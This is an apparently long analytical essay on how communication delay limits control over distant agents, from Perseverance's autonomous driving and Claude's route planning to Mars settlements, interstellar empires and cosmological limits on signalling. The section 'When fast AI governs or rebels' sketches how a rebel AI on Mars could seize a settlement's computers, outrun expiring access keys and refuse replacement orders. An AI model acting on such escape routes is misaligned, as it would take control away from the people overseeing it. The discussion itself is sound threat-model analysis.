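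Engineers still plan each day of the rover Perseverance, which landed in 2021. They send it a list of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and mark areas it must stay inside or avoid. The rover finds its own way between waypoints. Its software looks up to 15 metres ahead, checks the ground under each wheel and chooses a path around obstacles, according to *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), a report from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the mission.

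At 120 metres an hour, a fast pace for a Mars rover, Perseverance covers those 15 metres in seven and a half minutes. For a rock at the limit of its view, the delay ratio is therefore between 0.8 and 6, not counting the time people on Earth take to look at the picture. If the rover stopped every 15 metres to wait for instructions when Mars was at its farthest, it would cover about 70 metres in four hours instead of 480. Perseverance's longest drive up to the end of 2025 was 411.7 metres.

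Perseverance had driven about 90 per cent of its distance autonomously, compared with about 6.2 per cent for its predecessor Curiosity, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Perseverance is better at judging terrain. Delay cannot explain the difference, because both rovers are equally far from their controllers. In the earlier garrison model, delegation is worthwhile only if the governor's own misjudgments are small enough, and better software reduced the rover's misjudgments. Perseverance completed a marathon distance in June 2026, after five years and four months. Opportunity had needed more than eleven years, according to JPL's *NASA's HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026).

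In December 2025 Anthropic's AI model Claude planned two of the Perseverance rover's drives on Mars. According to NASA, Claude studied orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a route with waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. Engineers checked the commands in a simulation with more than 500,000 variables and made minor changes, for example at one narrow corridor where ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the sand on either side more clearly.

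Claude did this planning on Earth, and people approved it before transmission, so the rover had no more autonomy than before. The engineers estimated that using Claude would halve the time planners spent on each route.

Engineers still do the difficult work themselves. Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, point out that a rover stuck in sand needs extensive human help. In 2005 Opportunity sank into a sand ripple, and the team on Earth took 39 Martian days to get it out. Spirit became stuck in 2009 and never moved again. People on Earth also check that Perseverance's arm will not hit anything during a planned movement.

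Distance does little harm in these cases, because an hour's wait usually doesn't make a stuck rover's situation worse. If the response time was 39 Martian days, a 44-minute round trip gave a delay ratio of about 0.0008. Engineers can partly choose the response time by making a machine stop when it encounters something it cannot handle, which gives them time to decide.

A spacecraft flying past a moon cannot stop to wait for instructions. Ono and colleagues imagine one that notices a short-lived plume erupting from Triton, Neptune's largest moon. The spacecraft would have to confirm that the plume was real, work out a new course and check that the course was safe, long before an answer could arrive from Earth. Radio links also tend to carry much less data when a spacecraft is in trouble, so controllers on Earth have the least information when it most needs their help.

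A good subordinate has to adapt to circumstances as well as act without orders. Pioneer 4, an American probe launched towards the Moon in 1959, had no radio receiver, so a timer and a light sensor triggered its actions. It needed no orders, but it could not adapt and nobody could correct it. Later spacecraft could receive commands, which made them more adaptable but also more dependent on people on Earth. Ono and colleagues want the next generation to adapt without waiting for commands.

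### Which decisions move to the crew?

More than 80 experts on the ground monitor the International Space Station at any moment and can speak to its crew almost instantly. In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) examined real incidents and asked which ground duties the crew would have to take over as the round-trip communication delay grew.

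| Round trip | What moves to the crew |
|---|---|
| Almost none, as on the space station | Very little, because the ground can command the vehicle and intervene at once |
| 3 seconds, as on the Apollo flights | Piloting and other work that needs a hand on the controls |
| 5 to 10 seconds | In some incidents, catching the crew's own mistakes |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Some urgent decisions |
| About 10 minutes | The whole immediate response to a failure |

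The figures above three seconds are estimates, because there was no record of a real mission with a longer delay to study.

One of the incidents was the 1970 Apollo 13 accident. Controllers believed a failing fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module, to use as a lifeboat, and save navigation data, a procedure that normally took about 20 minutes. Mission control shortened the procedure as they went along. In a brief extract from the transcript, the astronauts asked a question or read back an instruction five times, and mission control replied each time.

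With Mars at its nearest, a single exchange would take 6 minutes, a delay ratio of 0.33. Five in a row would take 30 minutes, and by then the power would be gone. A complete written procedure would have needed only one message, but ground controllers were still working it out and kept learning from the crew what to change.

In 2013 a pump in one of the space station's two cooling loops shut down, and vital equipment risked overheating. Ground controllers began restarting it immediately. Half an hour later, they realised that the loop was still too cold. Solving the problem took 12 days of round-the-clock work and a spacewalk to replace the pump.

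If the same failure happened on the way to Mars, with a 40-minute round trip for signals, the delay ratio would be 1.3 for that first half hour and 0.002 for the 12 days. Four astronauts would have to interpret about 30 alarms. Two would restart the pump, one checking the other's work, while the other two decided what to switch off. Ground controllers would not risk sending commands without knowing the vehicle's current state. They could still do much of the later analysis, so even a crew with full authority in an emergency would depend on Earth for expertise.

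### Experiments with delayed speech

*Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies from twenty years of experiments. Only 15 were both relevant to spaceflight and designed to measure the effects of delay. None of those came from HI-SEAS, a well-known series of simulated Mars missions in Hawaii.

One of the 15 took place in orbit. In *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station*, Kintz and Palinkas (2016) describe how 3 astronauts and 18 ground staff carried out ten tasks, four of them with a one-way delay of 50 seconds. According to Karasinski and colleagues' summary, with the delay crew members rated their well-being and the quality of communication significantly lower, and reported stress and frustration. Three astronauts are a tiny sample. The astronauts thought that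 some of the tasks had needed too little conversation to be a good test, so a harder job might have shown a larger effect.

Delay has mixed effects on performance. In HERA, a NASA habitat in Houston, four out of five messages passed between teams reached their destination with no delay, but only one in five did with a delay of 180 seconds. In a laboratory experiment, delayed communication made teams slower to repair failures, mainly when they communicated by voice, but teams without a delay may have been more likely to make the wrong repair. Perhaps quick conversation encouraged people to act before they understood the fault.

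In *Organizing for Mars* (2023), Lungeanu, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues had four teams of specialists design a well for Mars with one-way delays of 0, 60 or 180 seconds. They found that delay affected how long people spent on tasks and who exchanged information with whom. Michigan State University's *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure* (2026), which describes further experiments in the same habitat, suggests that this is because people who cannot talk in real time find it harder to focus on the same problem at the same time. The researchers used a computer model to enlarge their small sample, so part of the evidence is simulated.

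A shorter delay is not always easier for the centre. In field tests on Earth that simulated Mars exploration, support staff with a five-minute one-way delay rushed to influence the work while they still could. With a ten-minute delay, they accepted having less influence and took a more measured approach. Another study from the same series found little difference between the two delays. The rushed staff resemble the ministers in London who had a slow telegraph to South Africa and could just about have intervened in time.

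Better preparation helps. Crews trained to keep track of delayed messages rated their communication with the ground about as highly on days with a delay as on days without one. In another experiment, new tools and procedures made coordination easier, and the crew's workload fell when there was a delay, though the controllers' workload still rose. In one study, controllers said the delay made it harder to assert themselves with the crew.

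### Do crews stop listening?

The best evidence on crew independence comes from a facility in Moscow. Its longest experiment, Mars-500, kept six men in sealed chambers for 520 days in 2010 and 2011. Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021) report in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* that the crew told mission control less and less about their needs and problems, and made more decisions themselves. Each side began to act on assumptions because it could not quickly confirm what the other thought, and both became dissatisfied and mistrustful.

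SIRIUS-19, a later experiment in the same chambers, confined three women and three men for 120 days. The one-way delay was five minutes except at the beginning and end, when the crew could use a telephone without delay. They held 320 telephone conversations with mission control in the first ten days, lasting 11 hours in total, and 34 in the last ten, lasting 1 hour 17 minutes. The crew sent about 200 video messages in the first week of isolation but only 115 to 120 a week by the end.

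Slow messages cannot directly explain why the crew made fewer telephone calls, because the telephone worked equally fast both times. The crew may have got used to managing alone, but they had also learned their work, and new crews have more questions. No comparable crew spent the 120 days without a delay, so the experiment cannot separate these two explanations. A 105-day trial for Mars-500 had the same weakness. Its crew reported better moods and more self-direction when they had more freedom to plan, but the delay began in the same period.

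For a distant ruler, the fall in reporting matters more than the bad feeling. These crews wanted their missions to succeed and had no empire to take over. Yet mission control knew less about them over time, and Supolkina and colleagues say that this sometimes prevented it from making good decisions. According to the interviews in Karasinski and colleagues' review, some crews in Houston ignored messages from the ground that were out of date or irrelevant to their current task. That was sensible, but a subordinate who decides which orders are out of date has a good deal of power.

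Four volunteers left a habitat in Houston on 31 October 2026 after 378 days in NASA's second yearlong simulation of life on Mars. Two weeks of debriefs were to follow, according to *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (Jspace News, 2026). *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026) reports that the crew had no real-time calls with family or friends. The first mission, which began in June 2023, also lasted 378 days, and NASA says it subjected the crew to isolation, confinement and limited resources. Such missions can test whether people cope with all these hardships together, but they are less suited to measuring the effect of delay alone.

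### Could Earth govern Mars?

According to the Space Review essay, jurisdiction "begins to decay with distance" when replies are so slow that the facts change before instructions arrive. Whether a delay is long enough for that depends on the matter being decided. The response times in the table below are rough illustrations.

| Matter to decide | Response time | Mars at its nearest | Mars at its farthest | Neptune |
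|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to stop an air leak | 10 minutes | 0.6 | 4.4 | 48 |
| Whether to negotiate with strikers who will shut down a mine tomorrow | 1 day | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| A new law on property | 6 months | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

On Mars, only the air leak has to be handled locally. A parliament on Earth could pass a settlement's laws, set its budget and hear its appeals. Lawyers in a courtroom on Earth could not cross-examine a witness on Mars, but they could exchange written questions or send somebody to ask them. Even at Neptune, a minister on Earth could answer the strikers on the same day.

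Communication between Earth and Mars would be far more like telegraphy than mail carried by sailing ship. A radio signal takes at most 22 minutes to reach Mars, less than a telegram took from London to Bombay in 1900. Radio can also carry pictures, accounts and sensor readings, so a government on Earth would not have to rely on a governor's twenty-word summary. The history of the telegraph suggests that officials on Mars would still keep much of their independence by acting first in a crisis and choosing what to report.

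About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact, so NASA usually stops sending commands to its spacecraft there for around two weeks. For a matter with a response time of one day, the delay ratio can then reach 14. A relay satellite away from the direct line could keep a settlement in touch, but without one, somebody on Mars would need full authority for those two weeks.

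### The next launch window

A ruler on Earth would find it much harder to send a force to Mars than to send an order. The flight takes six to eight months, and good launch windows come only every 26 months, when the planets are suitably placed. If ships were ready just as a window opened, the enforcement delay would be six to eight months. If a revolt broke out just after a window closed, the delay would be 32 to 34 months.

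Rebels can choose when to revolt, so Earth would have to plan for the longer wait. Messages reach Mars sooner than they reached Bombay in 1900, but soldiers could take longer to get there than they took to get from Madrid to Manila in the age of sail. A rocket with enough fuel could leave between launch windows or fly faster, but that would add to the cost of an already expensive army.

A ruler on Earth could govern Mars more cheaply if people there were willing to carry out orders. Suppose a governor is stealing and the ruler finds out immediately. If the local police obey, they can arrest the governor within the hour. If only a force from Earth can make the arrest, the governor may be able to keep stealing for another 34 months. By the earlier formula for deterrence, with a discount rate of 10 per cent, the salary needed to deter theft would then be about a third of what the governor could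 steal each year.

Supplies give Earth another form of control. A settlement that needs spare parts from every fleet has good reason not to offend Earth. But withholding a cargo harms loyal and disloyal settlers alike, and it has no effect until the stocks run out. Sensible settlers would keep large stocks, because a supply ship could be lost even if Earth were friendly. Earth would lose most of this control once the settlers could make their own air, food and machinery.

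### Should Mars be sovereign?

The astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra argued in *Sovereign Mars* (2022) that settlers should be independent of Earth's governments from the start, so that they could develop values and institutions that existing societies would find hard to try. This argument would apply even if signals reached Mars instantly, because a government that can easily supervise an experiment can also easily stop it.

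Ferguson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, instead assume several settlements, run by rival states and companies, that all remain under the jurisdiction of governments on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already requires states to authorise and continually supervise their companies' activities in space. A state could probably supervise a company despite a 44-minute round-trip signal delay, but compelling it to obey would take far longer.

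Ferguson and Haqq-Misra divide government into two layers. The survival layer consists of technical standards that everyone needs to stay alive, and the operational layer covers economic and political life, where settlements could differ. If one settlement's life support fails, its neighbours can help only if they hear the distress call on a common channel and their equipment fits its ports. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra assume that settlers will be selfish and competitive, but argue that the danger would still force them to agree on these standards.

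Their models are two international communications organisations. Twenty European states founded what is now the International Telecommunication Union in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks, and 22 countries agreed to form a postal union in 1874. Both organisations now give each member state one vote, and neither rules any territory.

Standards work well under delay because they are settled in advance. A committee on Earth can spend years debating the shape of an oxygen connector and still have it in place before an emergency. The standard then works like a conditional order that needs no message. The proposal is weaker on disputes where survival doesn't depend on cooperation. A settlement could use the common connector and still refuse to pay its taxes, and neither union has a force to send.

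Scholars disagree about who would rule inside each settlement. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra cite Waller, who thinks the first settlements will almost inevitably be authoritarian in practice, because a small, isolated group may die if nobody is clearly in command. Others they cite think democracy or rule by technical experts is more likely. Air leaks are a reason to give somebody on the spot emergency powers like those of a ship's captain, but not control of property or elections, since there is plenty of time to ask Earth or the settlers about those.

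### Would separation lead to war?

A much more pessimistic argument about Mars has circulated online. It holds that communication constraints would make the cultures of Earth and Mars drift apart, and eventually their technology too. Neither society could then know what weapons the other had, only that the other might destroy it without warning, so one of them would eventually strike first.

Critics replied that Britain and Australia were once months apart by mail, yet Australians showed no wish to attack Britain. They added that people on Earth and Mars could watch the same news, study on each other's planets and send weapons inspectors. The argument's defenders answered that nineteenth-century societies changed slowly and had no weapons that could destroy a world, and that small differences would grow over hundreds or thousands of years. Other critics doubted that the differences had to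 grow so large. One planet might be able to watch the other closely, or technology might stop advancing before a settlement became self-sufficient. Another pointed out that there could be more than two worlds, and that the others might punish an attacker.

The first step, from delay to cultural drift, is the weakest. A delay of 22 minutes would spoil conversation, but it would hardly stop people from reading the same books or following the same quarrels. A different environment, different work and few visitors seem likelier causes of drift. The critics' inspectors would need to live on the other planet, because inspectors sent after an alarm could take almost three years to arrive.

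Slow travel also makes a surprise attack harder. A weapon sent by the usual route would take at least six months to arrive, while light from its launch would arrive in minutes. If the other side saw the launch, it would have months to intercept the weapon or fire its own, so striking first would give little protection against retaliation. This reasoning fails if an attacker can hide the launch or smuggle weapons in beforehand. It also fails for a cyberattack, which travels as fast as any other message.

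### When fast AI governs or rebels

For an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, a 44-minute round trip would be a subjective delay of about a month. At a million times human speed, it would be 84 years. The AI could still govern human settlers from Earth much as a human government could, because the strike and the property law would take as long as before, and it would have more time to think about them. It would need a local controller for air leaks, as a human government would.

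Other fast minds on Mars would be harder to control. Suppose an AI there could take over a settlement's computers in one minute. On Earth, a centre 20,000 km away would have a delay ratio of about 0.003 and could intervene if it noticed. On Mars the ratio would be between 6 and 44, so the takeover would be complete before the first report of it reached Earth. A rebel on Earth would have to think a million times as fast as a human to escape control by speed alone, but on Mars an ordinary fast computer program might be enough.

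The enforcement delay would then give the rebels time to expand their industry in a way human rebels could not, because human rebels would be limited by the number of workers in the settlement. If an AI on Mars could run factories that doubled their output every six months, they would be producing about fifty times as much after 34 months, when the first force from Earth might arrive. Earth would still start with vastly more industry, which could also grow, but it would have to ship whatever it built to Mars.

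The Space Review essay suggests an embargo that uses expiring access keys, which would have to last long enough to cover a loss of contact. If the Sun can block messages for two weeks and there is no relay, a key that controls life support must last longer than that, or loyal settlers will die. An AI that rebelled just after a renewal would then have at least two weeks to replace the system that checks the keys. That may be plenty of time for a fast AI, though far too little for a human crew.

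The centre can replace an AI subordinate by radio, a weakness that a human governor does not have. NASA already updates the software of distant spacecraft from the ground. If a replacement AI took up one terabyte and the link carried 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take a little over nine days, whereas a human successor would need at least six months to reach Mars. If a trustworthy copy were already in storage on Mars, Earth could put it in charge with a single short message. But a rebel AI that controlled the computers on Mars could refuse the order.

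## Could one authority govern several star systems?

A government on Earth could pass property laws for settlers on Mars, or even near Neptune, because a new law can usually wait six months and an answer takes only hours. An answer from the neighbouring star Proxima Centauri takes eight and a half years, so the delay ratio for the same law is 17. The table gives the waits for more distant colonies, assuming that a force travels at a fifth of the speed of light, far faster than any spacecraft has flown.

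| Distance from the centre | Round trip for a message | Voyage for a force |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years, to Proxima Centauri | 8.5 years | 21 years |
| 25 light years | 50 years | 125 years |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 5,000 years |
| 87,400 light years, the diameter of the Milky Way | 175,000 years | 437,000 years |

In the earlier garrison model, orders based on news from Proxima would typically be off by about 500 soldiers for a garrison of about 1,000. The ruler should therefore let a governor decide the number unless the governor wants over 500 more soldiers than are needed. Punishment works even less well. If only a force from Earth can remove a thieving governor, he can steal for 25 years while the news travels to Earth and the force travels back. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the salary needed to deter him would be nearly twelve times what he could steal each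 year. On Mars, the salary needed was about a third of what a governor could steal each year.

The centre could still decide a few slow matters. If the colonists needed thirty years to build their next starship, the delay ratio would be about 0.3 and Earth could choose the ship's destination, though the colonists could ignore the choice.

### One lifetime of light

The best-known argument that no ruler could hold colonies in several star systems comes from astronomers looking for aliens. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) criticise explanations of why no aliens have come to Earth that treat a whole species as one culture. They argue that a culture depends on people acting together, which becomes harder as messages take longer to arrive and coercion has to be exercised from farther away. An "interstellar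 Napoleon", they say, could not control colonies farther away than light travels in a lifetime. Beyond that distance there would be many separate cultures with a common origin, which they compare to the early human bands that spread out of Africa on foot, connected only by word of mouth.

For a ruler who lives eighty years, the limit is eighty light years, but in practice it would be tighter. A ruler who took power at thirty would live to receive answers only from colonies within 25 light years, and only one answer from the farthest of them. More than a hundred stars lie within that distance, so this limit alone does not rule out a small empire of several systems. The delay ratio is a more serious obstacle to an empire of that size.

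The argument also depends on the assumption that rulers die and cultures change quickly. Spanish rule in Mexico survived the death of Philip II because the Council of the Indies carried on without him. By the same reasoning, an institution that kept its purpose for three centuries could govern across at most 300 light years. An AI might keep its purpose for much longer.

### A ruler who can wait

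Even mortal rulers could in principle outlast these delays by travelling close to the speed of light, because clocks on their ships would run slow compared with clocks on planets. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, imagine an entire civilization living on such ships. A ship would accelerate at about the strength of Earth's gravity for ten years of its own time, until its clocks ran 10,000 times slower than clocks on planets, and then brake for another ten years. Each trip would cover about 20,000 light years, and the ships would meet at agreed points so that people could change ships. A traveller could cross the Milky Way in about a century of ship time.

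Reiss and Feng estimate that a civilization that used the Sun's whole output could power tens of thousands of these ships. A richer one could arrange more than 600,000 black holes in a ring, whose gravity would bend the ships' paths into a closed loop. They suggest that this loop could become the seat of a central authority. Moving the black holes would take about two million years, but only a few centuries by the ships' clocks.

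Time would still pass at the normal rate for everyone outside the ship. Humanity went from hunting and gathering to launching probes into interstellar space in about 10,000 years, which would be one year on a ship this fast. A ruler could set out for a planet of hunters and find it armed on arrival. The ships would also be easy to destroy, because a 100 kg object in a ship's path would strike with roughly the energy of the Chicxulub asteroid impact, which is linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs. As with a mind that slows its thinking, rebels would have just as long to act, so the ruler would have to make every subject live slowly too.

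Even long-lived civilizations might not unite. In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) simulated civilizations that arise independently at random times and places in a broad ring of the Milky Way. A new civilization joined an older one's group only if the older one's signals reached its location before it emerged, because otherwise it would already have its own customs.

In one set of runs, civilizations lasted about 100,000 years. When their starting dates had a standard deviation of 100 million years, every civilization was in a group by itself until the model contained more than 300 of them. With a standard deviation of one million years, the number of groups fell to about three. Adding one ancient, long-lived civilization did not unite the rest. Forgan concludes that a single group forms only if all civilizations last much longer than a million years and arise close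 together in time.

Colonies are an easier case than Forgan's civilizations because they start with their founders' customs. But the simulation shows that, however long the sender is willing to wait, a message has influence only if it arrives before its recipients have chosen their own course.

An immortal ruler could therefore keep up with some matters that change very slowly. A star like the Sun burns for about ten billion years. For a policy on how fast to use up such a star, the delay ratio across the Milky Way would be about 0.00002, the same as for a property law on Mars at its nearest. But colonists who disliked the policy would have more than half a million years before a force could arrive.

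Stationing forces closer to the colonies would help for a while, but the motion of the stars would slowly separate the forces from the colonies. Wright and colleagues point out that neighbouring stars drift apart at speeds comparable to those of today's space probes, so a star has new neighbours after about 100,000 years.

### Could a federation reach the stars?

The centre of a federation has less to do than the centre of an empire, because the members run their own affairs and the centre mainly prevents conflict between them. Crawford (2012), in *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*, comments on a 1948 lecture in which the writer and philosopher Olaf Stapledon proposed a "commonwealth of worlds", each with its own kind of humanity. Crawford, a planetary scientist, thinks a federation would suit such a commonwealth within the solar system, because it can combine local variety with unity at the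 top and can grow by admitting new members. He finds any unified government between the stars "far more doubtful" because of the communication delay.

Voting would be difficult in a federation whose members live up to 25 light years from its capital. A proposal would take 25 years to reach the farthest voters, their votes would take 25 years to return, and news of the result would take another 25 to reach them. If the proposal were amended, the process would have to start again.

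Crawford is more hopeful about looser ties. If cultures last for hundreds of thousands or millions of years, he thinks communities might form across a galaxy, and perhaps across the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda. Such a community could share science and art, since a discovery is still useful when it arrives late. But a federation also has to stop its members from attacking one another, which is difficult if help takes too long to arrive.

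On paper, existing law would give governments on Earth wide powers over a colony. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, explains that the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim territory anywhere in space, including around other stars. But a state keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers and the people aboard, wherever they go. Its representatives may also inspect other states' installations after giving reasonable notice, though an inspector travelling to Proxima at a fifth of the speed of light would take about 21 years to arrive.

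In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Earth would have formal authority and the colonists real authority. Haqq-Misra accepts that delay may make some local autonomy inevitable. He also doubts that states would create an interstellar authority. The United States and several other countries have stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because it gave an international body jurisdiction over the seabed. Haqq-Misra calls his expectation a working hypothesis, and three or four treaties are a small sample for predicting interstellar politics. The physical constraints he describes are more certain. An interstellar colony would have to be self-sufficient, so Earth could not control it by withholding spare parts, as it might for a time with a colony on Mars.

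Scholars of international relations call the absence of any authority above states "anarchy". Kevin Kohler's essay *Cosmic Anarchy and Its Consequences* applies the term to space. A forum post written for the consultancy Arb Research cites the essay as a powerful but not completely conclusive case that a government in the solar system could not effectively govern colonies for long, except perhaps those around the nearest few stars. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that nobody can keep order by punishing offences across millions of light years, so any enforcement has to be local.

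### Why a government might ban colonies

Robin Hanson argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a government may prefer not to have colonies if it can see that it will lose control of them. He expects a strong world government to emerge within a few centuries and to manage problems such as overpopulation, economic competition and the drift of values between generations. Independent colonies could undo this, because their populations could grow rapidly, their values could change and their industries could outcompete those at home. They would also lower the status of the central government's leaders.

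The government could try to keep colonies under tight control, but Hanson thinks this would be very hard. Requiring central approval would be impractical over such distances, and distant colonists could not take part as equals without slowing every decision. Worse, a single colony that permanently escaped control could cancel every success by expanding and founding others.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this risk grows. Suppose each colony has a one in a thousand chance of escaping control in any century, independently of the others. With N colonies, the chance that at least one escapes in a century is

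1 − 0.999^N

If each colony independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping control in a given century, the chance that at least one escapes in that century is about 1 per cent for ten colonies and 63 per cent for a thousand. Over ten centuries, the chance for ten colonies rises to about 10 per cent. A government that cannot tolerate even one escape therefore has a reason to found very few colonies, or none.

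A garrison in each system would not solve the problem. One of Hanson's readers asked why a garrison should obey a capital 25 light years away when replacements and supplies would take generations to arrive. Distant officials have disobeyed before, as when Wellesley doubled the East India Company's territory even though the company had forbidden its officials to extend it.

A ban on leaving the solar system would be easier to enforce than a ban on expansion by people who have already left. Launch sites within the solar system are hours away by radio, and police could be stationed near them. A ship that got away might still be caught. If it left at a fifth of the speed of light and a pursuer followed a year later at a quarter of light speed, the pursuer would catch it about one light year out, well before Proxima. The ban would fail if the fugitives had the faster ship or hid their launch.

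But the ban would have to survive every change of government for millions of years, and Wright and colleagues' objection to treating a species as one culture applies here too. Another reader pointed out that people escape even from North Korea. A starship is much harder to hide than a person crossing a border, though advances in technology might make it easier to build one in secret.

Hanson developed the idea while speculating that some UFOs might be visitors from a civilization with such a ban, but his reasoning about governments does not depend on that speculation. He admits that a civilization that stayed home would be at a great disadvantage if it met one that had expanded. He puts such a meeting roughly a billion years away, and thinks officials might give it little weight compared with more immediate concerns.

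Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, expects many advanced civilizations to stay compact, more like city-states than empires, even without a ban on expansion. He argues that minds no longer shaped by biology would lose the urge to spread, and that beyond a certain size, delay and limited bandwidth would make a civilization less efficient. He also argues that forces raised to conquer colonies could be turned on citizens at home. This may describe most civilizations, but a ruler who feared even one escape could not rely on it, because a minority that still wanted to spread would be enough to cause one.

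### Bringing the resources home

A government that wanted resources from other stars without creating rivals could send machines to collect the resources. Ćirković mentions this option briefly, and the Arb Research post develops it. The machines would build equipment to extract energy and materials and send both back to the solar system. The government would need machines that either could not found a self-sufficient settlement or could be trusted not to. If the machines could copy themselves, they could go on to more stars. The government would directly control how people used the resources, instead of depending on colonists whose values might change.

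The post, written by someone with no scientific background, acknowledges that shipping resources home would be less efficient than using them where they are found. The loss depends heavily on speed. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 per cent of the energy contained in its mass. Accelerating the same kilogram to a fifth of the speed of light takes about 2 per cent, even with a perfect engine. Shipping hydrogen home at that speed would therefore use about three times as much energy as the fuel could supply, not counting braking.

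Transporting fuel at a hundredth of the speed of light would use less than 1 per cent of the fuel's energy, but a cargo from Proxima would take more than 400 years to arrive. A patient ruler could accept that delay, since cargoes that left every year would also arrive every year. The first cargo from the far side of the galaxy would take millions of years.

The other problem is controlling the machines. A machine that can copy itself, harness a star and launch cargo across interstellar space can do most of what a colony needs to do. Its instructions would have to keep it from becoming one, and nobody on Earth could correct a fault in them at Proxima in less than eight and a half years. A reader of the post raised the related difficulty that a government able to fix its agents' values permanently would have less reason to avoid settlement, and the author agreed. Harvesting is most attractive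 to a government that can trust simple machines but not colonists.

### Colonies that can never answer

The limits described so far only delay messages, but some messages between distant galaxies would never arrive. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so galaxies not held together by gravity are moving apart ever faster. A light signal sent today can eventually reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.6 billion light years.

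In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist S. Jay Olson (2022) starts with the distance of 16.6 billion light years, Rmax, and subtracts from it for every activity that takes time. The amount subtracted is the distance light could have covered in that time. He measures all distances as they are today, which removes the effect of the universe's later expansion.

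Suppose ships spread out from home at a speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light, and found a colony at distance R. The voyage uses R ÷ v of the budget. If the colony then signals home, home replies, and so on, each signal uses a further R. For exactly n signals to fit,

R ÷ v + n × R = Rmax

and so the farthest colony that can exchange n signals with home is at

R = v × Rmax ÷ (1 + v × n)

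With n = 0, the formula gives the distance to the farthest colony that the ships can ever reach. With n = 1, it gives the distance to the farthest colony that can report home once after it is founded. With n = 2, the colony can also receive an answer, which is the minimum needed to govern it by orders. The distances below are in billions of light years.

| Speed of expansion | Farthest colony | Farthest that can report home | Farthest that can report and get an answer | Share of the volume that can never report |
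|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 of light speed | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 42% |
| 0.26 of light speed | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 50% |
| Close to light speed | 16.6 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 87.5% |

If colonists travel at close to light speed, the farthest colony that can report home is half as far away as the farthest colony of all. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so only one eighth of the volume colonists can reach is close enough to ever send a signal home. A colony can receive an answer to its report only if it lies within a third of the maximum distance, which is one twenty-seventh of the volume.

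Expanding slowly would keep a larger share of the colonies in contact, but the centre could hear from less territory overall. At close to light speed, it could hear from about fourteen times as much territory as at 0.26 of light speed, though the extra speed would add even more territory that is out of contact.

For some time, the home government could still send messages to colonies that could not reply, because its earlier signals would have enough time to reach them. It could issue instructions but would never learn whether anybody had followed them.

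Colonies in nearer galaxies could exchange more signals with the Milky Way. Olson estimates that a colony in NGC 300, a large galaxy about 6 million light years away, could exchange roughly 2,770 before the expansion of the universe cut it off. That is about 1,385 reports with answers, several times as many as Spain could have exchanged one after another with a viceroy in three centuries. But even the first answer would take about 12 million years. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, the estimate falls to about 70 signals. Galaxies within the Local Group have no such limit, because gravity keeps them together.

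An immortal ruler could wait 175,000 years for an answer from across the Milky Way, and a mortal one could slow the clocks. Neither method would work for a colony beyond Olson's limit, because its signals would never reach home. Faster thinking, more bandwidth and better engines on messenger ships would not help either, since the calculation already assumes that signals travel at the speed of light. However, the limit depends on the standard account of the universe. If the acceleration of the universe's expansion weakened in the distant future, more signals might get through.

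Olson uses the result to examine Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence concerned only with its home planet would still want to gather resources from the rest of the universe, to calculate better plans or build stronger defences. Such an AI would gain nothing from colonies too far away to report home, so it would have no reason to expand beyond that distance. The limit may be much closer for cargo. If the cargo travelled at a fifth of the speed of light, like the ships, it could return only from within about 1.7 billion light years.

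Expansion might continue past that point for other reasons. Olson notes that each new colony might see some value of its own in settling the next galaxy. Expansion could then continue even if the colonies' goals drifted far from the founders'.

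## Can a ruler send its goals instead of its orders?

A colony near Proxima Centauri would wait eight and a half years for an answer from Earth, and a colony beyond Olson's limit would never receive one. A ruler could try to make such questions unnecessary by giving the colonists, before they left, its own goals and conditional orders for the situations it could foresee. If the colonists kept those goals exactly, there would be no goal gap, and the ruler would lose little by being far away.

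### Letters to submarine commanders

The British government uses a small version of this strategy. Each of its four nuclear-armed submarines carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, in a safe inside another safe. According to Forces News, the four letters are identical and apply only if a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain and everyone in authority has died. Nobody would then be left to answer a submarine commander's question, so the communication delay would be infinite.

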